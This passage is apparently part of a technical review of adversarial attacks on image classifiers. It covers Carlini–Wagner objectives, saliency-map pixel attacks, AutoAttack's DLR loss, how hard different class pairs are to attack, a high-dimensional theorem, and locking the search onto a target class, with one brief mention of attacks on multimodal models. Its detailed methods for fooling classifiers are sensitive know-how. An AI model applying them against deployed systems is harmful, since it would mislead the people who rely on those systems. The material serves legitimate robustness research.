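| f₅ | uncertain | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆ | (zₘ − zₜ)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇ | softplus(zₘ − zₜ) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two of the published formulas contain misprints. The paper gives f₁ as −lossₜ + 1, which decreases as pₜ decreases. With the sign reversed and log 2 as the constant, f₁ reaches zero when pₜ is 0.5, where no other class can have a higher probability. The paper gives f₅ as −log(2pₜ − 2), the logarithm of a number that is never positive. Either −log(2pₜ) or log(2 − 2pₜ) would reach zero when pₜ is 0.5, but the first is the same as the corrected f₁, whose results differ from those for f₅, and the second has the same weakness as f₄, which performed badly. The row for f₅ is therefore hard to interpret.

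The logit margin f₆ did best. It reached the target every time, and with less change than the other objectives that always succeeded. The mean change for f₂ is lower but misleading, because it covers only the 44% of attacks that worked, which were presumably the easier ones. When the target was the hardest class for each image, f₂ succeeded in 18% of cases and f₆ in 100%. Among the objectives that never failed, cross-entropy did worst, needing 25% more change than f₆. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer, but their figures support this only within that group.

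### Why probabilities make a poor objective

The three objectives that often failed, f₂ to f₄, use probabilities directly. Carlini and Wagner found that along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the logit of the target class rises at a nearly constant rate. Its probability follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The gradient of pₜ shows why:

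∇pₜ = pₜ × (∇zₜ − the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over all classes i)

When the target class has a probability of one in a million, the factor pₜ makes the gradient a million times smaller. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) around the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example.

This makes it impossible to choose a good c. At the start, c has to be about a million to outweigh the distance term, and the average for f₄ was indeed 10⁶. Once the image has moved a little, the gradient grows steeply and the same c is far too large. The search then follows whatever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of distance. The gradient of a logit margin stays much steadier, so one value of c can work throughout.

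Carlini and Wagner apply this explanation to f₁ too, but the formula for cross-entropy does not support it. The logarithm cancels the factor pₜ, so the gradient stays strong even when the target class is very improbable. In the worked example, lowering the cross-entropy of b gives the vector (−0.26, 1.93), while raising the probability of b gives (−0.009, 0.068), which points the same way but is 28 times shorter. The larger changes with f₁ more plausibly come from its sideways movement, which adds little to their size with three classes but may add more with ten.

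### Choosing c and keeping pixels in range

The worked example also shows the effect of c. With squared L2 distance and the margin objective for b, the quantity to minimise is x₂² + c × (3 − 2x₂)⁺, and for values of c up to 1.5 the minimum lies at x₂ = c. With c = 0.5, the input moves only a third of the way to the boundary, and with c = 1.5 it reaches the boundary exactly. Any larger c gives the same answer in theory, because f₆ is already zero at the boundary and cannot fall further.

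On real networks, a large c leads to larger changes because the first steps are too greedy. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 with f₆. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. They chose the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases this gave a change within 5% of the smallest found with any c, and in 98% of cases within 30%. To find this c, they ran 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, for a total of 200,000 gradient steps per image and target. Using 1,000 steps per round usually came close to the final result.

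The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Projecting them back after every step can confuse an optimiser such as Adam, which carries momentum over from earlier steps and does not expect its position to change in between. Another method lets the pixels take any value and clips them only inside the objective. But once a pixel has gone well past the limit, small changes to it have no effect, its gradient is zero, and the search cannot tell that bringing it back would help. Carlini and Wagner's solution was to search over a new variable w for each pixel:

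xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a mid-grey of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. The optimiser can set w to any value without producing an invalid image.

With f₆, this change of variables gave a mean change of 3.47, compared with 4.11 for clipping inside the objective and 3.41 for projection. It was no better than projection on average, and the choice of objective mattered much more. Carlini and Wagner searched over continuous values, then rounded the result because image files store only whole numbers. When rounding made an attack fail, they searched the neighbouring whole-number values for one that worked.

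### Picking pixels from a saliency map

All these methods change many pixels slightly. An attacker with an L0 budget can instead change only a few pixels, but by any amount, and has to decide which ones. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* chooses them with a saliency map, which scores each possible pixel change by how useful it would be. The scores are computed from the Jacobian, a table of gradients that lists how fast each class's output changes with each pixel.

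For handwritten digits, the algorithm scores pixels in pairs. It computes two sums for each pair:

- α is the combined effect of brightening both pixels on the output for the target class.
- β is their combined effect on the outputs for all other classes, added together.

A pair qualifies only if α is positive and β is negative, and its score is −α × β. The algorithm sets the two pixels of the best pair to full brightness, removes them from the candidates, and recomputes the Jacobian for the new image. It stops when the classifier outputs t, when it has changed the allowed number of pixels, or when no candidates remain.

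The method uses pairs of pixels because very few single pixels would qualify. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the target by 5 and the other classes by a total of 1, while brightening a second pixel lowers the target by 1 and the other classes by a total of 4. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but together they give an α of 4 and a β of −3, for a score of 12.

These outputs are the ten values just before softmax, not the probabilities. Softmax produces extreme derivatives, which made the map less accurate. Using probabilities would also make one of the two sums redundant, because any increase in the target's probability lowers the total of the others by the same amount.

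The paper describes the algorithm as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". It takes the option that looks best at each step and never undoes a choice, even if a later pixel makes an earlier one unnecessary. On 10,000 test images of digits, with each of the nine wrong digits as the target in turn, the attack succeeded in 97.05% of cases. Successful attacks changed 4.03% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded less often.

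The scoring rule can reject the best change, as the three-class example shows. Raising x₂ is the best way to reach b, but it lowers no other logit, so β and the score are both zero. Raising x₁ doesn't help b, and raising both values also raises a, so the pair fails too. The algorithm would stop without changing anything, although b is only 1.5 away.

Searching over pairs also takes more computation on larger images. A digit image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while a 299 by 299 colour image has about 36 billion pairs of values. Carlini and Wagner present their L0 attack as the first published one to achieve targeted misclassification on ImageNet.

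### Losses in use in 2025 and 2026

Current attacks reuse parts of these methods, which date from 2013 to 2016. Most white-box robustness tests now combine projected gradient descent with some form of logit margin. The usual tool is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that RobustBench, the reference benchmark for defences, uses it.

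AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent in which the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and is halved whenever progress stalls. One of these raises the cross-entropy of the source class. The other is targeted and runs once for each of nine target classes. The remaining two are FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary and is also targeted, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses all four, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it was ineffective against the models tested.

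The targeted gradient attack in AutoAttack uses a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. They introduced it because of a weakness in cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but in the worked example it would reduce the probability of a to exp(−1000), which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the source class's cross-entropy would then be zero, and an untargeted search would have no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found such a case in a published defence, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work again.

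A plain margin keeps its direction under such scaling, but its size still depends on the scale. DLR divides the margin by another difference between logits, so that the scale cancels out. With z₍₁₎ for the highest logit, z₍₃₎ for the third highest and z₍₄₎ for the fourth, the targeted version is

targeted DLR = −(zₛ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The attack raises this number. The denominator averages the third and fourth logits because, if it used only the third and t were the third class, the fraction would equal 1 regardless of the image and its gradient would be zero.

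The numerator compares t only with the source class, so the loss can be positive even when a third class has the highest score. AutoAttack still succeeds in that case, because it uses target classes only to find misclassifications and counts any wrong answer as a success. An attacker who needs class t has to compare it with every other class, as f₆ does.

Yu and colleagues kept cross-entropy and normalized the logits' scale instead. Before applying softmax, their loss divides the logits by the gap between the top two and multiplies them by a factor that it recalculates at each step to keep rounding errors small. In the worked example, the gap is 1. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 would increase the gap to 1,000, so the division would restore the original values.

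They compared the losses on many defended classifiers, using projected gradient descent with 100 steps. The table shows results for four of these classifiers on small photographs, with a budget of 8/255. The figures give robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
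|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.60% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |

The choice of loss changes measured robustness by one to three percentage points for most defences, but by 39 for neural level sets, which look twice as robust as they are when attacked with cross-entropy alone. The margin loss is not always better. Against MMA training, attacks using any single loss succeeded on at least seven percentage points fewer images than AutoAttack's combination of attacks.

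Besides the rounding problem, a search that only maximises cross-entropy can end up with a failed attack when a successful one exists. Suppose one change to the input gives the source class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The cross-entropy loss for the source class is 0.92, and the classifier is still right. If another change gives the source class 0.45 and the wrong classes 0.55 and 0, the loss is lower, at 0.80, but the classifier is wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a small classifier on which this happens. The change with the highest cross-entropy leaves the label correct, while a margin-based search finds a change of the same size that makes it wrong.

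*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure in practice. One model kept some of its accuracy against a cross-entropy attack with a budget of 255/255, even after extensive tuning. That budget lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so adversarial examples existed and the search failed to find them. The researchers switched to a loss they call DLR, though their formula has no denominator and is just the logit margin.

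Cross-entropy works much better when the attack has a target class. The gradient of lossₜ vanishes only when pₜ is close to 1, and by then the attack has succeeded. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) ran Square Attack on ResNet-50, an ImageNet-style network, with up to 15,000 steps per image. The untargeted attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin. The attack succeeded on 99.0% when it used cross-entropy with one favourable target class per image. Square Attack uses no gradients, so rounding can't explain the weak untargeted result. The untargeted search probably divided its effort among several wrong classes.

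Targeted attacks have no single standard loss. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses the margin for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones. Attacks that have to transfer to another model often maximize only the target class's logit.

*STROKE* (2026), a black-box attack that draws strokes over an image, directly uses the target class's probability as its objective, the kind that often failed for Carlini and Wagner. A flat gradient matters less here because the attack never computes one. It proposes a stroke, queries the model and keeps the stroke if the probability rises at all. Once it has covered a set share of the image or reached its stroke limit, it removes strokes one at a time and tries replacements, so unlike the saliency map attack, it can correct bad early choices.

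## Why some class pairs are harder than others

Even with a good objective, an attacker needs a larger change for some class pairs than for others. A classifier of handwritten digits has 90 pairs of source and target class, because each of the ten digits has nine possible targets. Papernot and colleagues compared all 90 in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, using the saliency map attack, which brightens two pixels at a time.

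### Ninety pairs of digits

The 90,000 attempts on test images included about 1,000 for each class pair. An attempt failed if the classifier still did not output the target class after the attack had brightened 14.5% of the pixels. The results fill two matrices, each with a row for every source class and a column for every target class. One gives the success rate for each pair, and the other gives the average share of pixels changed in its successful attempts.

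| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits to start from | 0, 2, 8 | 1, 7, 9 |
| Digits to reach | 1, 7 | 0, 8, 9 |

Pairs with low success rates also tended to require changing more pixels. The column for target 1 had both the lowest success rates and the largest changes. Some of this correlation results from the 14.5% limit, because attacks that need to change more pixels reach it more often.

To find out why some pairs were harder, Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. In the harder pairs, the attack had to change more pixels before the network stopped assigning the image to the source class. After that, reaching the target class took about the same amount of further change for every pair. They link the difference to the network's confidence, which is higher for some source digits than for others.

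The network's confidence in the original picture does not depend on the target class, so it could explain why an 8 is harder to start from than a 1, but not why the same 8 is harder to turn into a 1 than into a 0.

Some pairs are probably harder because the attack only brightens pixels. The digits are white on black, so the attack can add strokes but cannot erase them, which makes it easier to turn a 1 into an 8 than an 8 into a 1. Two results from other digit networks fit this explanation. Carlini and Wagner found that their network classified an all-black image as 1 and an all-white image as 8, so brightening an image probably moves it away from 1 and towards 8. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) reported that a network classified most of one million random noise images as 8. A matrix for attacks that darken pixels would be a good test, but Papernot and colleagues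 give only overall figures for those attacks, including a success rate of 64.7%.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks can both brighten and darken pixels. Their hardest pair under L0 and L-infinity was 7 to 6, which was also one of the few pairs with a visible change under L2. The hardest pair in the earlier study was different, and there 7 was an easy digit to start from and 6 was not among the hard ones to reach. Carlini and Wagner tested only one image of each digit, so their exact ranking means little. Still, a pair that is hard for one attack and network may not be hard for another.

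### Hardness and adversarial distance

Papernot and colleagues wanted one number per pair that took both the success rate and the size of the change into account. They call it hardness:

H(s, t) = ∫ d(τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate, and d(τ) is the average share of pixels changed when the attack succeeds at that rate. They estimated the integral by running the attack with nine limits on the share of pixels it could change, from 0.3% to 38.3%. Suppose three limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, and the attack changes an average of 1%, 2% and 4% of the pixels. The hardness is the area under the line through these points, which is 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%.

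Hardness can mislead when an attack often fails, because the integral covers only the success rates that the attack achieved. If another pair had the same average changes but success rates of only 10%, 20% and 30%, its hardness would be 0.45%, although it is clearly the harder pair. Hardness is therefore a fair way to compare pairs only when their success rates at the largest limit are similar. The digit pairs probably came close to this, since 97% of all attempts succeeded at a limit of 14.5%.

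Hardness also requires thousands of attacks. A defender would rather know in advance which inputs are at risk, so Papernot and colleagues proposed a second measure, the adversarial distance from an input x to a target class t:

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of positive entries in the saliency map for t) / (number of entries)

The program computes the saliency map once, for the unaltered image. The adversarial distance is the fraction of the map's entries that are not positive, so if 98 of 784 entries are positive, the distance is 0.875. A value near 1 means that few changes initially look useful, which suggests a difficult target. The average distances over 1,000 images formed a matrix that resembled the hardness matrix. Papernot and colleagues then defined a network's robustness as the smallest adversarial distance over all inputs and targets.

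Despite its name, this is a count of useful pixels, not a distance. In the earlier example with three classes, where the saliency map has no positive entry for the nearby class b, the adversarial distance to b is 1, the maximum. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) keeps the name but redefines it as the L2 distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack needs for a class pair. This takes longer to compute because it requires running the attack.

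### Best-case, average-case and worst-case targets

Because targets differ so much, a single figure for "targeted attacks" depends on how the researcher chose them. Carlini and Wagner report three:

- The best case tries every wrong class and keeps the one that needs the smallest change.
- The average case picks a wrong class at random.
- The worst case tries every wrong class and keeps the one that needs the largest change.

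"Best" means best for the attacker, and the best case has the same goal as an untargeted attack. In their comparison of objectives on handwritten digits, attacks using the logit margin needed mean L2 changes of 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 in the three cases. The table compares these with results for their final attacks and for the saliency map attack. L0 figures are pixel counts.

| Images | Attack | Measure | Best | Average | Worst | Worst ÷ best |
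|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Margin, in the comparison of objectives | L2 | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 | 3.1 |
| Digits | Final attack | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| Digits | Final attack | L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| Digits | Final attack | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| Digits | Saliency map | L0 | 20 | 56 | 180 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Final attack | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
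| ImageNet | Final attack | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | Final attack | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |

A better search shrinks the gap between easy and hard targets. On digits, the saliency map attack needed nine times as many pixels for the worst target as for the best, while Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed only four times as many. The final L2 attack also has a much smaller spread than the version in the first row. Carlini and Wagner don't explain the difference, but the final attack restarts from several random points, which helps it avoid poor solutions. So some of the difficulty in Papernot and colleagues' matrices probably comes from their search rather than the classifier.

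The spread is much larger on ImageNet. With more classes, a picture is more likely to have both a very similar wrong class and a very different one. The ImageNet figures probably understate the spread, because Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 randomly chosen targets to save time.

A class far from the source class may not share a decision boundary with it. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) illustrates a case where other classes lie between the two, so a small change to the picture moves it into one of those instead. For the same reason, attacks may be easier when the source and target are similar, although the evidence from current models is weak. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) covers attacks on 12 models that answer questions about images, in which the attacker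 alters one picture so that the model responds as if it were another. On all 12 models, the two original pictures were more similar on average in the successful attacks than in the failed ones. The differences were small, and the researchers sorted the attacks only after seeing the results, so choosing a more similar target might not raise the success rate.

### A theorem about the cost of a target

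Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the choice of target matters less as images get larger. They proved a theorem in which the relative extra cost of a chosen target shrinks towards zero as n, the number of values in the image, grows. It extends an untargeted result from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

Both results treat the set of all possible images as an n-dimensional cube in which every value runs from 0 to 1. They rely on concentration of measure, which here means that almost every point in the cube is close to any set that fills at least half of it. The share of the cube that lies further than an L2 distance ε from such a set is at most exp(−πε²). This bound is 4.3% at a distance of 1 and less than four in a million at a distance of 2, however large n is. By comparison, the cube's longest diagonal is √n, which is 111 for a 64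 by 64 pixel colour image and 693 for a 400 by 400 one.

Average brightness gives some intuition for this. Images with an average value below 0.5 fill half the cube, and the boundary of that half is where the average is exactly 0.5. In an image of random static, high and low values nearly cancel, so the average is very close to 0.5. The image's L2 distance from the boundary is typically about 0.29 for any n. Crossing the boundary takes a smaller change to each value in a larger image, because the changes add up over more values.

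An untargeted attack only has to reach a point outside the source class's decision region. If that region fills less than half of the cube, concentration applies directly, because the rest fills more than half. A target class's region usually fills much less than half of the cube. The theorem therefore assumes that every decision region fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, and that V₀ does not shrink as n grows.

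The proof expands the target region by adding all points within a given distance of it. Expanding by

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to make it cover half the cube. To see why, suppose it still covered less than half. The uncovered part would then fill more than half, and the original target region would lie further than ε₀ from it. But at most exp(−πε₀²) of the cube, which equals V₀, can be that far away, so the target region would have to be smaller than the theorem allows. Once the expanded region covers half the cube, a further expansion by ε covers all but exp(−πε²) of it.

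The leftover points are a tiny share of all possible images, but the real pictures of a class could still be concentrated there. The theorem rules this out with the assumption that the density of each class never exceeds a fixed limit U, where a density of 1 everywhere would mean that the class's pictures were spread evenly over the whole cube. The probability that a picture from the source class is among the leftover points is then at most U × exp(−πε²).

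Let γ be the mean squared change per value, so that ε² = nγ. With a probability of at least 1 − U × exp(−πnγ), the classifier either already assigns the picture to the target class or can be made to do so with a mean squared change of at most

γ × (1 + √(ln(1/V₀)/(πnγ)))²

The paper's final formula has an extra 2 in front of the square root. That version is also valid, but the proof supports the tighter version without the 2.

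The factor after γ represents the added difficulty of choosing the target. It shrinks as images get larger, because ε₀ is a fixed distance while ε grows with image size if the change per value stays the same. The table shows this for V₀ = 0.001, which gives ε₀ = 1.48, and γ = 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical change of 1% of the brightness scale.

| Colour image | n | ε | ε + ε₀ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
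| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.11 | 2.59 | 5.5 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 2.22 | 3.70 | 2.8 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 4.43 | 5.92 | 1.8 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 6.93 | 8.41 | 1.5 |

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem compares two upper limits, not the smallest changes that work. An untargeted attack may succeed with a change far smaller than γ, and a targeted attack could then need one many times larger without contradicting the theorem.

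The theorem also does little to explain why an 8 is harder to turn into a 1 than into a 0. The limit depends on the volume of the target region and the density of the source class, but not on how similar the two classes are. Even the volume has only a small effect, since a region a thousand times smaller than the one in the table would raise ε₀ only from 1.48 to 2.10.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

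Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the minimum volume V₀ reasonable because the regions of m classes together fill the cube, so their average volume is 1/m. But some regions could still be very small. Borji and Lin gave several ImageNet classifiers one million noise images with faint patterns. Depending on the classifier, between 539 and 999 of the 1,000 classes received no images. This is only rough evidence, because the patterns did not sample the cube evenly and the images were much smaller than the classifiers' training images.

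The argument can hold even if the regions are small, because the factor still approaches 1 as long as ln(1/V₀) grows more slowly than n. The factor does not approach 1 if the volume of a region shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The limit on class density is a much bigger problem, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show. They measured how much of the cube each class occupies in their datasets of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated images. For each class, they computed the volume of a box containing all its images, with sides aligned to the main directions in which the images varied. They report this as λ, where the volume is exp(−λn).

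If classes were spread over the cube as the theorem requires, λ would be close to zero. When image size increased from 32 by 32 to 96 by 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for vegetable seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for generated images. For the seeds at 32 by 32, 0.80 means a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. A class that fits into such a small box must have a very high density somewhere inside it, so U is at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless γ is above about 0.25, which corresponds to changing every value by half the brightness scale.

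These volumes are estimates. The method needs more images than there are values in each image, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping, compressing and otherwise altering a much smaller number of originals. The altered copies may not cover everything a class can look like, so the true volumes may be larger. But the guarantee for small changes would hold only if they were larger by about a thousand orders of magnitude.

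A robust classifier may also be possible when classes are tightly packed. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that one can exist only if at least one class has most of its images in a very small volume. The three datasets appear to meet this condition, but the classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check that for real images.

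Shafahi and colleagues had already argued that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions, n. For example, if a picture is enlarged by turning every pixel into a block of identical pixels, n grows but the picture contains nothing new. Fooling a classifier that averages each block and then works as before takes the same mean squared change as for the small picture, so the extra dimensions have not made it easier to attack.

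### Measurements at four resolutions

Since the theorem does not apply to these images, only experiments can show whether the extra change that a targeted attack needs really falls. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to get four resolutions, which changed n but kept the content. The table gives the ratio of targeted to untargeted mean squared change at each resolution, for whichever of 16 classifiers was hardest to attack.

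| Dataset | Target class | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Vegetable seeds | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| AI generators | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| AI generators | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

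For the average target, the ratio of L2 distances (the square root of the ratio of squared distances) fell from 1.95 to 1.50 on vegetable seeds and from 1.89 to 1.62 on food. On AI-generated images, the ratio first fell and then rose above its starting point. The researchers attribute this to numerical noise, because the changes at the highest resolution were extremely small.

They also point out that the difference between the targeted and untargeted figures shrank as resolution increased. This is weaker evidence than the ratios, because the untargeted figure fell by a factor of about 6 on food, 15 on vegetable seeds and 22 on generated images. The difference would have shrunk even if the ratio between the two figures had stayed the same.

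The figures can be compared more closely with the proof if they are converted to L2 distance. In the proof, the extra distance for a chosen target is constant. In the converted figures, that extra distance fell from 2.7 to 2.3 on vegetable seeds between the lowest and highest resolutions, but rose from 1.7 to 3.2 on food and from 0.8 to 1.2 on generated images. The ratio for food fell only because the untargeted distance grew faster, from 2.0 to 5.2. The ratios on two datasets move in the direction that the theorem predicts, but the distances do not follow the proof closely.

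Changes of classifier also complicate the comparison. The food results are the least affected, because the same type of network with the same defence was the most robust at every resolution. On vegetable seeds, the type of network changed after the lowest resolution. On generated images, it changed twice, and the classifier used at 400 by 400 first resizes every picture to 224 by 224, so its network does not receive the full 480,000 values. The switch to this classifier could explain the rise in the ratio just as well as numerical noise could.

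The researchers also attacked every class pair separately. They report that higher resolution made every pair easier to attack and that none was practically impossible. They leave open whether this is due to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks.

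## How the choice of target steers the search

When an attacker accepts any wrong class, a successful search still ends in a particular one. The objective and the randomness in the search determine which class that is. The search can also waste effort on classes it never reaches.

### Class drift

Many untargeted attacks only lower the probability of the true class. The probabilities add up to one, so other classes must gain what the true class loses, but the objective does not specify which. *Opportunistic Target Selection* calls the search's wandering between wrong classes "class drift".

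Suppose an attack tries random changes to a picture of a bus and keeps any change that lowers the probability of "school bus".

| | School bus | Truck | Fire engine | Lead of school bus over the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 70% | 15% | 15% | 55 points |
| After the first change | 60% | 28% | 12% | 32 points |
| After the second change | 58% | 17% | 25% | 33 points |

The attack keeps both changes, although the second undoes most of the progress towards "truck" and leaves "school bus" slightly further ahead of the next-highest-scoring class. A search targeting "truck" would have rejected the second change.

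An untargeted search that lowers the logit margin would also have rejected the second change. The margin compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class, so the search in effect reselects its target at every step. After the first change, that target is "truck". If the second change had instead raised "fire engine" to 35%, the search would have kept it and switched its target to "fire engine".

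### Locking onto the leading class

*Opportunistic Target Selection* tests another remedy for drift. The attack starts untargeted, and after a few steps it picks the wrong class that the classifier rates most probable. It then aims at that class until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the attack runs out of steps. Any wrong answer counts as a success, so the target only guides the search.

The researchers tried this with three black-box attacks:

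- SimBA adds or subtracts one wave pattern at a time and keeps the change if the true class becomes less probable.
- Square Attack changes random square patches. It normally uses the margin, but the researchers gave it cross-entropy so that drift could occur.
- Bandits uses the model's scores to estimate the gradient.

They ran each attack untargeted, with the lock, and with an "oracle" target, which was the class that the untargeted run reached. A real attacker could not know this class in advance. With 100 photographs and five ImageNet classifiers, this made 4,500 runs. Each run had an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 steps for SimBA and Square Attack or 5,000 for Bandits. The table gives the success rates.

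| Attack | Version | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Untargeted | 43% | 46% | 85% | 84% | 77% |
| SimBA | Locked | 70% | 52% | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| SimBA | Oracle | 70% | 51% | 93% | 89% | 78% |
| Square Attack | Untargeted | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Square Attack | Locked | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Square Attack | Oracle | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
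| Bandits | Untargeted | 25% | 28% | 37% | 49% | 47% |
| Bandits | Locked | 24% | 24% | 35% | 41% | 46% |
| Bandits | Oracle | 25% | 25% | 33% | 43% | 47% |

On ResNet-50, the lock raised SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70% and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%, almost as high as with the oracle target. The gain persisted when the researchers repeated the runs with five random seeds. On the other four classifiers, SimBA gained only one to six points, and Square Attack had no room to improve. The evidence for a large benefit therefore comes mostly from ResNet-50.

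The lock also changed the direction of the search. After 500 steps of SimBA on ResNet-50, the untargeted perturbation was about 80 degrees from the oracle run's perturbation, so the two had little in common. With the lock, the angle was about 30 degrees. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the locked and oracle runs have the same objective whenever they aim at the same class.

A target helps only if it is well chosen. Fixing a random wrong class as the target on ResNet-50 reduced the success rate to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, far below the untargeted rates.

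The runner-up class for the original picture was usually a good target. Aiming at it from the start gave SimBA 79%, compared with 80% for the lock in the same test. Square Attack scored 96% both ways, and 99% when it ran untargeted for five steps before choosing, a gain of about three pictures. SimBA always locked onto the original runner-up, because its small changes did not alter the ranking. Square Attack's patches disturb the ranking more, and it chose the original runner-up in only 64% of runs.

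### Three cases where the lock does not help

In the earlier 15,000-step test, Square Attack with the margin succeeded on 98.7% of pictures, and adding the lock made no difference. This is to be expected if drift was the problem, because the margin already follows the leading wrong class. With cross-entropy, the lock raised success from 85.0% to 98.0%. The margin was still faster, averaging 1,453 steps compared with 1,791 for cross-entropy with the lock.

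The margin needs only the difference between two logits, which equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. An attacker who sees all the probabilities can therefore use the margin, although the paper argues that the lock remains useful in this case because the margin requires logits. The lock has a clearer advantage when the model returns only a ranking of the classes.

Neither the lock nor the oracle target helped Bandits, so a poor choice of target cannot be the reason. The researchers' explanation is that an estimated gradient already gives the search a consistent direction. This fits the gradient of cross-entropy, which weights each wrong class by its current probability and so favours the leading one. SimBA and Square Attack, by contrast, accept any random change that lowers the true class's score, whichever wrong class gains. However, Bandits had the lowest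 success rate on every classifier, so something other than drift must have limited it.

The third case is adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. On two such networks and 50 pictures, SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, with no significant difference between the three versions. For most pictures, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never did. On the ResNet-50 network, only nine or ten pictures were in between, where a better direction could make a difference. With so few pictures, the test could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

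### Where untargeted examples land

If the runner-up is usually a good target, untargeted examples should often end up in classes that the classifier already ranked highly. The transfer study by Ozbulak and colleagues supports this. In it, 71% of the wrong answers were among the network's original top five, which included the correct class and only four of the 999 wrong ones. The top two wrong classes alone received 59.6%.

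Each attack in that study aimed at a selected class on the first network. Ozbulak and colleagues use "untargeted" for cases where the second network assigned the picture to a wrong class other than the target. In those cases, that class was usually close to the picture's own. For cats and their relatives, which make up only 13 of the 1,000 classes, 51.3% of wrong answers stayed within the group, compared with about 1% if they had been spread evenly across the classes.

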